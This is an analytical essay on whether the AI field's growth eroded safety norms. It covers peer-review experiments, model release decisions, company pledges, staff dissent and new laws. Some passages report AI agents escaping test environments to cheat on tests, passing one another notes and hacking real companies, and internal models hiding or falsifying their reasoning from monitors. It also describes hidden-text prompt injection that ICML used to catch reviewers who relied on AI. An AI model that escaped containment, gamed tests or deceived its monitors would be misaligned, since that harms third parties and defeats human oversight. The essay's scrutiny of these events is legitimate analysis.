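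Reviewers' experience is harder to measure than their number. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that ICLR listed 8,950 reviewers in 2024 and 18,325 in 2025. At least 51% of the 2025 reviewers were therefore not on the 2024 list, though many may have reviewed for other conferences. The number of area chairs, the more senior researchers who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, rose by only 32% while submissions rose by 60%.

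*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports a similar strain. The chairs had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more were doing the job at NeurIPS for the first time. They also noticed reviewers raising a paper's score to end an argument with its authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private. This was a lapse in candour, but the chairs blamed fatigue and did not say whether newcomers did it more often. No conference seems to have published the share of experienced reviewers over a long period, so the second half of Lipton and Steinhardt's explanation remains plausible but untested.

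### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its programme chairs had two independent committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but they had only 22 in common. A different committee would therefore have rejected about half of the papers the conference accepted.

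Much of this disagreement came from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence, who were the programme chairs, split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

Shared judgment accounted for 1.28 of the variance in review scores, differences in leniency for 0.24, and personal opinion for 1.27. After correcting for leniency, shared judgment made up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variance. If the other half is personal opinion, even conscientious reviewers would often disagree, so inconsistency alone does not show neglect.

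In 2021, the chairs repeated the experiment to find out whether growth had made reviewing worse. They picked 10% of submissions at random, duplicated them, and assigned each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

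| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues found "no evidence that the review process has become noisier with increasing scale." Submissions had grown by 27% a year between the experiments, the same average pace as from 2021 to 2026. This is among the best evidence against the dilution view, because it compares the same practice before and after a large influx. But the 2014 sample was small, so disagreement could have risen by about four percentage points without the experiments detecting it.

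Two committees can also agree without judging papers well. Cortes and Lawrence point out that they would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. If newcomers had lowered everyone's standards, both committees might have accepted the same weak papers. The experiments show that reviewers did not become noticeably less consistent, but they cannot show whether reviewers became less demanding.

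Nobody has repeated the experiment since the hiring boom began. The nearest substitute is *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a statistical study that used the public scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee for each paper. Submissions grew 24-fold in that time. Estimated disagreement between committees rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The rise was 0.62 points a year when Huang assumed two reviewers per paper throughout, but about two-thirds of it disappeared once the analysis included withdrawn papers. The method is weaker than an experiment because the scores date from after reviewers had seen one another's opinions, which makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. The main version of the model also understated the disagreement found in 2021.

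### Reviewers who let AI do the reading

Consistent scores would be less reassuring if the reviewers had not read the papers. For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two rules. One banned AI language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the work. ICML did not assign anyone who preferred the permissive rule to the ban.

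*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked for violations. They added hidden text to every paper, which an AI model would read but a person would not see, instructing the model to include two odd phrases in its review. They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. The check identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 people who had agreed to the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

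The trap could catch only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and copied its answer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, a larger share of reviewers admitted breaking the rules than the trap had caught. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of reviewers under the ban had used AI, and that 36.5% of those under the permissive rule had used it in a forbidden way. Only 1,486 people, including area chairs, answered out of almost 20,000, so the true figures could be quite different. Many respondents cited their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed.

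It is less clear that the reviews got worse. Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, in which the choice of rule made almost no difference to scores or acceptance rates. Reviews under the permissive rule were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. But because so many people ignored the ban, the trial compared the two rules more than it compared reviewing with and without AI.

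Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the violations. The 398 reviewers whose papers ICML rejected were serving because they had submitted a paper and were qualified to review, and they made up almost four-fifths of those caught. We don't know their share of all the reviewers under the ban, so we can't say whether they broke it more or less often than others. The ban is too new to have eroded, but it protects an older expectation that reviewers will judge a paper themselves, and nobody knows how often they failed to do so before AI made it easy.

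### Penalties and limits on newcomers

As the conferences became less able to rely on informal duties, they wrote more rules. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) finds that ICLR's policies shifted from feedback and monitoring towards punishing people and limiting who could submit. In 11 cases in 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, reviewers who neglect their duties can have all their submitted papers rejected, regardless of quality.

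Some new rules are meant to keep papers accurate. ICLR searched submissions for references to publications that did not exist, a common error in AI-written text (ICLR, 2026). At least three people checked each suspect paper, and the chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference. The chairs also ran two AI detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had marked as entirely AI-written. They left area chairs to judge whether those reviews were poor, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use AI only to improve the wording.

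ICLR's 2027 rules let people who have never published at a major conference submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In an argument much like the dilution view's, ICLR says that a stable field will have enough experts to review everything, but a field with many more newcomers than experts may not. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. Those that reached full review succeeded about half as often as papers with an author on the programme committee, although some were excellent.

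Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule and found that it would save only about 4% of reviewers' time without improving the choice of papers. First-year authors made up 29% of the simulated authors but led 76% of the papers the rule blocked. The simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else, and ICLR's acceptance figures give some reason to doubt that. Still, the conference may drive away newcomers who would have become veterans, as Wikipedia's editors did.

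### From GPT-2 to published weights

Developers also have to decide whether to hold back models that people could misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for disinformation, spam or impersonation. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It hoped that this staged release would give researchers time to study the risks and encourage other developers to do the same.

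Many researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its work. In August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing, which was cheap enough that one company could not delay the technology by withholding its model.

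Developers have since taken different approaches to releasing their models. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the numbers that make up the trained model, private and from 2020 let customers use the model through its own servers. That allowed the company to cut off people who misused the model and to charge for it. Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, but somebody leaked them within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version. Many companies now publish weights, which they cannot take back if a danger emerges later.

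Holding back weights was never a norm across the field. In 2019 most machine learning researchers valued sharing code and models more, because it let others check and extend their work. Today's open releases therefore don't show that growth eroded a shared habit of caution. A developer can also publish weights and still be cautious. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

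The norm of openness about how the most capable models work has faded. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it disclosed neither, citing competition and safety. Secrecy makes a dangerous model harder to copy, which may justify the change, but it also makes a company's claims harder for outsiders to check. Company leaders made this decision, and an influx of inexperienced researchers does not explain it.

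### Statements about harm

Few machine learning papers discussed possible harms before NeurIPS began to require a statement on the subject in 2020. The next year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors could answer yes, no or not applicable to whether they had discussed any negative effects on society. ICML later required an impact statement, but gave authors a ready-made sentence to use if they thought no particular consequence needed highlighting. A researcher can satisfy that rule without thinking about harm, which is the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

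Reviewers in the 2021 experiment also agreed little about which papers raised ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance, but far too few to suggest a common standard. Researchers had not yet settled what the norm meant, so growth could hardly have eroded it.

The conferences have since put very different amounts of effort into ethics review. NeurIPS reports that it had 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 and 641 in 2025, although the later figure may cover more kinds of submission. ICML had 56 in 2026, or one for every 440 submissions. Ethics reviewers mostly see papers that somebody else has flagged, so adding more of them will not help much if ordinary reviewers miss the problem.

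Safety reports are a newer practice that has spread during the boom. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks with the model in March 2023, and frontier AI companies now usually publish something similar with a major release, though sometimes late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. This supports the formalisation view, since a voluntary practice became a legal duty within three years. However, a company can publish a thorough report and still release a model that its own tests suggest it should delay.

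## Safety commitments and staff dissent inside leading AI companies

Frontier AI companies have made promises about when they would stop, and their staff sometimes object publicly to the companies' conduct. These promises and protests are easier to trace than everyday caution because someone announces them. Since 2024, the companies have changed several commitments, lost control of models during tests, and faced resignations, petitions and leaks. For most of these events, we can at least ask who made the decision and whether newcomers influenced it.

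### How OpenAI lost its safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. In October it disbanded a smaller group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for more powerful AI.

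These events came after OpenAI doubled its staff in 2023. But Leike complained about how the company divided its computing power, which its leaders decide, not new recruits. Sutskever's departure had another likely cause that also involved the leadership, since he had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier.

The people who left OpenAI were experienced. Baron and colleagues found a similar pattern at Silicon Valley firms, where changing the organizational model drove out long-serving staff. Leike and several others went to Anthropic. Their moves weakened caution at OpenAI but may have strengthened it at Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did.

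Leaving OpenAI could also be expensive. Journalists revealed in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they already owned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Long-serving employees had the most to lose because they owned the most shares. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

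In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It also argued that tests often did not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous, and that one company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards by itself. None of these reasons concerns new staff. Jared Kaplan, who defended the change publicly, is a co-founder and had been there longer than almost anyone.

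This looks like erosion under the definition used for norms, because Anthropic offered neither evidence that the hazard had shrunk nor a new safeguard that did the same job. But the written promise it gave up had apparently never forced it to pause, and its practice may not have changed. In November 2026, Anthropic told the news site Axios that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

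Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever its rival does, a company scores one point more by racing than by pausing, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing. Replacing every recruit with a veteran would not change this, but replacing the leaders might. If a company's leaders disliked endangering people enough to subtract two points for racing, pausing would score higher whatever the rival did. Competition therefore explains Anthropic's decision only when combined with its leaders' values and how reckless they believe their rivals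 are.

Anthropic's later statements leave its intentions unclear. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's share-sale filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Three weeks later, on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to pace both training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". That sounds like a return to the old pledge, but it sets no threshold, so no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

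### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on the test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had passed one another notes for months beforehand and had also breached a second company. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests, and later reported a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents.

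OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and filters the company uses on public versions. Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals, which is to learn the most it could do for a determined criminal, but that doesn't justify watching the test less closely.

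Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, though he did not name a specific case. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release do not represent how they use their models. If he is right, a company could pass its own published tests while taking larger risks internally, which is another form of decoupling.

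Somebody with authority must have accepted running the tests this way, which fits the leadership view. The misconfiguration is harder to explain because neither company seems to have published who set up the tests, how long they had worked there or whether they skipped a check. After the door-plug accident, the NTSB could describe the Boeing team's inexperience because its investigators had interviewed the workers. Without a similar investigation, a mistake by a new employee remains as plausible as a shortcut by an experienced one. Four companies had such incidents within months, which suggests a shared way of working rather than one company's hiring, particularly as Google and Meta are much older than the other two.

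After another escape in September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. The water utility's crews made a similar choice when they handed back a job, but a company in a race loses more by stopping. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders would still stop after an accident. It also suggests that whatever they changed during the first pause was not enough.

### A resignation after four months

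On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were not acting responsibly and were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

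Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). On the selection view, we would not expect this from someone who joined at boom-time pay, though he still held shares in OpenAI and could afford to give up the equity better than most. He was also not a newcomer in the sense that matters most to the dilution argument, since he had spent three years in the field.

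He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence of what an insider expected, not of skipped safety checks. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pushing on. In prisoner's dilemma terms, a company that overestimates its rivals' recklessness will underestimate the value of pausing alone.

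Several current colleagues endorsed his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Amodei also replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*. He then published a plan to keep building AI.

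Growth may have eroded concern about risk elsewhere at Anthropic, but it had not done so among these people. Coxon and Amodei both believed in the danger but disagreed about what to do about it, so a survey of attitudes could have found them in near-complete agreement on the day one of them quit.

### A petition that chief executives signed

Six weeks earlier, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The petition does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

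A petition that the chief executive has signed is hardly dissent, and most people had little to lose by signing. Even so, about a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names (267, compared with 867 who gave them), according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of the anonymous signers may have disliked publicity, and others may have doubted that their employer would always welcome the signature.

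The list gives names, employers and some job titles but no starting dates, so it cannot show whether newcomers were less willing to sign than veterans. A few signers mention their experience in their comments. Stephanie Chan of Google has worked in AI for a decade, and her colleague Matthew Rahtz has spent three years testing what AI systems can do. But people with long experience may be more inclined to mention it. A researcher could look up the named signers' careers and compare them with those of colleagues who did not sign, though the quarter who signed anonymously would still be missing.

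By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed the petition, according to the programmer Simon Willison. They came from several companies, and their total equalled only about a quarter of Anthropic's staff in September. Those who did not sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the petition and others may have wanted something stronger. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote that no company was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down rather than wait for the government.

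### What scarce researchers can demand

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have gone beyond petitions to challenge executives and shape company policy. They have this power because they are scarce, the companies cannot build better models without them, and rivals are eager to hire them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

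Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. At Anthropic, researchers complicated a deal with the Pentagon.

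The shortage of researchers that pushed up salaries also gave them the power to refuse, and some used it to demand more oversight of their own work, which is the opposite of what critics of high pay predict. But the researchers with the most bargaining power mostly made their reputations before the boom, so we can infer little from them about those who came for the money. Engineers whom a company could replace within a month have far less power, whatever they think about safety.

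The researchers may also get too much credit. OpenAI told Curi that its policy ultimately follows from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once regulation seemed inevitable, executives had reason to help write it in a form they could accept. A bill that OpenAI supports under pressure from its staff may look much like one it supports to head off a stricter one.

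### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company as saying they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they belonged to the safety team and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

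A company that builds dangerous technology has to protect its secrets, and staff who share them without permission may be breaking a safety norm. But outside evaluators can find faults only if somebody tells them what to look for, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers who had spoken publicly about risk may discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals did more to uphold safety norms or to weaken them.

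Even if the dismissals were fair, they may discourage other staff from raising concerns. Air traffic controllers stopped reporting their errors because the system usually punished those who did. A newcomer at OpenAI who hears that three safety researchers lost their jobs may not know, or believe, the company's reasons. A drop in concerns raised in the months after the firings would therefore be a bad sign, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that there are fewer problems.

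### Fears about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

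Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several described executives as out of touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

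Anthropic's point is serious because unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A company could be praised for withholding a model and still run it every day with fewer safeguards than the version its customers use. People who judge a company's caution by what it releases will miss this internal use.

The report draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but very few for a survey. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and "familiar with the internal debates" could include people who work for neither company. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a journalist than people who are not. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but it cannot show how many people are on each side, or whether recent recruits are on a different side from veterans.

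### Anthropic's culture after the hiring

Nolan reports the most direct testimony about growth. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety", meaning competition over who can build AI most carefully, and that it still followed its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

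Dilution would produce this complaint, since most of Anthropic's staff now come from outside the AI safety community. However, veterans of any growing company tend to miss its early days, as Mortenson's did. Former employees may also have left because they were unhappy, and they know the company only up to the day they left. Because Nolan's sources are anonymous, readers cannot check how long they worked there, what they saw or whether they still hold shares. "At times struggled" could mean that engineers skipped safety checks, or only that people talked casually about AI risk less often.

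As Anthropic grew, it also became a large business and prepared to sell shares, so the same testimony would be consistent with its leaders coming to care more about revenue.

The share sale may give the newer staff more influence over safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and had a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. In that case, it would matter a great deal whether the company had hired people who cared about its mission or about the share price. Recruits could not dissolve the trust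 without the co-founders, however.

### Promises that become law

Governments have begun to replace the companies' promises with legal requirements. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them, restrict their sale, and fine the companies that make them.

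The first binding rules came about three years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 36 years for steamboats. That is fast by historical standards, but Anthropic grew roughly twentyfold over those three years.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter pace for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. A fine that size could change companies' incentives in the prisoner's dilemma, especially because rivals would face it too.

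California's law largely holds companies to plans they write themselves, which makes promises harder to break but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though it gave other reasons and the timing may be a coincidence. Still, regulators who want demanding commitments from companies have to set a minimum, or the most careful company will face the greatest legal risk.

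It is also unclear how the laws apply to the 2026 incidents. The EU's act excludes research and testing that companies do before they market a model, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The companies meant their tests to stay in a closed environment, but the models reached real businesses, so lawyers could argue for or against the exclusion. If it applies, the rules are weakest for the unreleased models that staff fear most.

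California forbids the largest AI developers to punish certain safety employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. The law does not cover reports to private safety organisations, so it would probably not have protected OpenAI's three researchers even if they had been warning of such a danger. Under the law, newcomers no longer have to learn from colleagues whom they can safely tell.

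At the federal level, AI companies' safety commitments are still voluntary. OpenAI and other companies signed a safety pledge with President Trump in late September 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that, after the Axios report on unreleased models, Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to advanced AI development. Of these measures, examiners would most resemble boiler inspectors or the NRC staff stationed at every nuclear plant, because they could watch how a company uses a model before anyone outside has seen it.

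### What each view got right

| View | What it would lead us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers dilute norms | Caution weakens most on teams with the most recent recruits | Former staff say growth strained Anthropic's culture, but nobody has published a comparison of teams |
| High pay attracts less careful people | Recruits from the boom years put money first | One recent recruit gave up his shares, and some of the best-paid researchers pressed for regulation; little is known about the rest |
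| Formal rules replace informal norms | Binding rules and inspection arrive after a lag | California and the EU have binding rules, but these rely heavily on companies' own plans and tests |
| Competition and leadership erode norms | Commitments weaken when the pressure to race grows, whoever is on the staff | Executives disbanded OpenAI's safety teams, and Anthropic dropped its pledge because of what rivals might do |

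Competition and leadership best explain the changed commitments. Founders and executives made those decisions, and Anthropic's gave competition as their main reason. This explanation fits less well with OpenAI's two pauses in training and its support for stricter bills, which came while competition was intensifying. Anyone defending it would have to argue that accidents and a shortage of researchers had temporarily made caution less damaging to the company than speed.

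This conclusion depends partly on what outsiders can see. Companies announce new policies, and journalists can name the executives who approved them. Outsiders rarely learn that a new engineer skipped a safety check or that a colleague did not know the check existed. If newcomers were diluting norms, most of the evidence would be in internal records of tests, reviews and near misses, which the companies do not publish. The public record would therefore make leaders look responsible for the erosion whether or not newcomers contributed to it.

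Anthropic's share sale offers a way to separate the effect of incentives from that of dilution by new recruits. On 19 November 2026, employees could start selling their shares and managers gained outside investors to please, but the workforce was almost the same as the day before. If concerns, delays and reports of mistakes became rarer on every team in the following months, that would suggest incentives were the cause, whereas a decline only on teams that kept taking in recruits would suggest dilution. People had expected the sale for months, so some of the change in incentives came earlier, and a careful comparison would have to start well before November.
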